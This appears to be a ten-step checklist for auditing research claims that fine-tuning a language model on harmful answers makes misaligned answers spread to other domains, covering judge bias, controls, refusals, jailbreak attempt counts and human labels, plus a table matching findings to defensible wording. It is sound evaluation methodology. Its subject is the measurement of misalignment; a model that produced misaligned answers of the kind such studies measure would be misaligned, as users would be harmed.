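1. **Write the claim as a difference between two rates.** Name the two domains, the evaluated model, the judge and the standard for a good answer. If the standard or the human reference changes between the domains, say so before calculating anything.
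2. **Read the questions.** Remove any that touch the training domain, and find out whether the researchers chose them before seeing the answers.
3. **Look up the same two rates before training.** A gap that was already there is not a failure to generalize.
4. **Check that training worked in its own domain.** Otherwise a null result has no bearing on transfer.
5. **Find the control.** To blame harmful content, a study needs a model trained on the same prompts with good answers, and preferably one trained on odd but harmless data.
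6. **Recalculate with every response in the denominator.** Include incoherent answers, refusals and missing verdicts. For jailbreaks, check that each method had the same number of attempts, since repeated tries collect false alarms.
7. **Work out the judge shift that would explain everything.** If a change of one or two points in the false-alarm rate would do it, stop here unless there are human labels.
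8. **Rescore the same outputs.** Use a judge from another model family and several cut-offs, and state whether a score on the boundary counts.
9. **Look for human labels from both domains and every condition.** They should include responses the judge did not flag. An error rate borrowed from elsewhere needs a transport audit.
10. **Compare the difference itself.** Calculate it from the human labels alone and see whether the judge's figure is close.

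The outcome decides how strongly anyone can state the result:

| What the audit finds | Wording it permits |
|---|---|
| One judge, with no human labels from the new domain | "This judge scored the answers lower in the new domain." |
| Several judges and cut-offs agree on the direction, still without labels | "The direction does not depend on the judges we tried. We have not measured their errors." |
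| A plausible judge shift could produce the whole difference | "The scores differ, but we cannot say whether the model does." |
| The untrained model shows the same gap | "The domains score differently. Training did not widen the gap." |
| A confirmed rise over the untrained model, with no matched control | "Misaligned answers became more common after fine-tuning." |
| A confirmed rise over a matched control | "Bad answers in the training data made misaligned answers more common." |
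| Human labels from both domains confirm a difference | "The model does worse in the new domain, by about this much", with the interval |
| The interval includes both zero and a difference that would matter | "The test could not tell." |
| The whole interval lies within a margin set in advance | "The behaviour carried over to this domain, to within this margin." |
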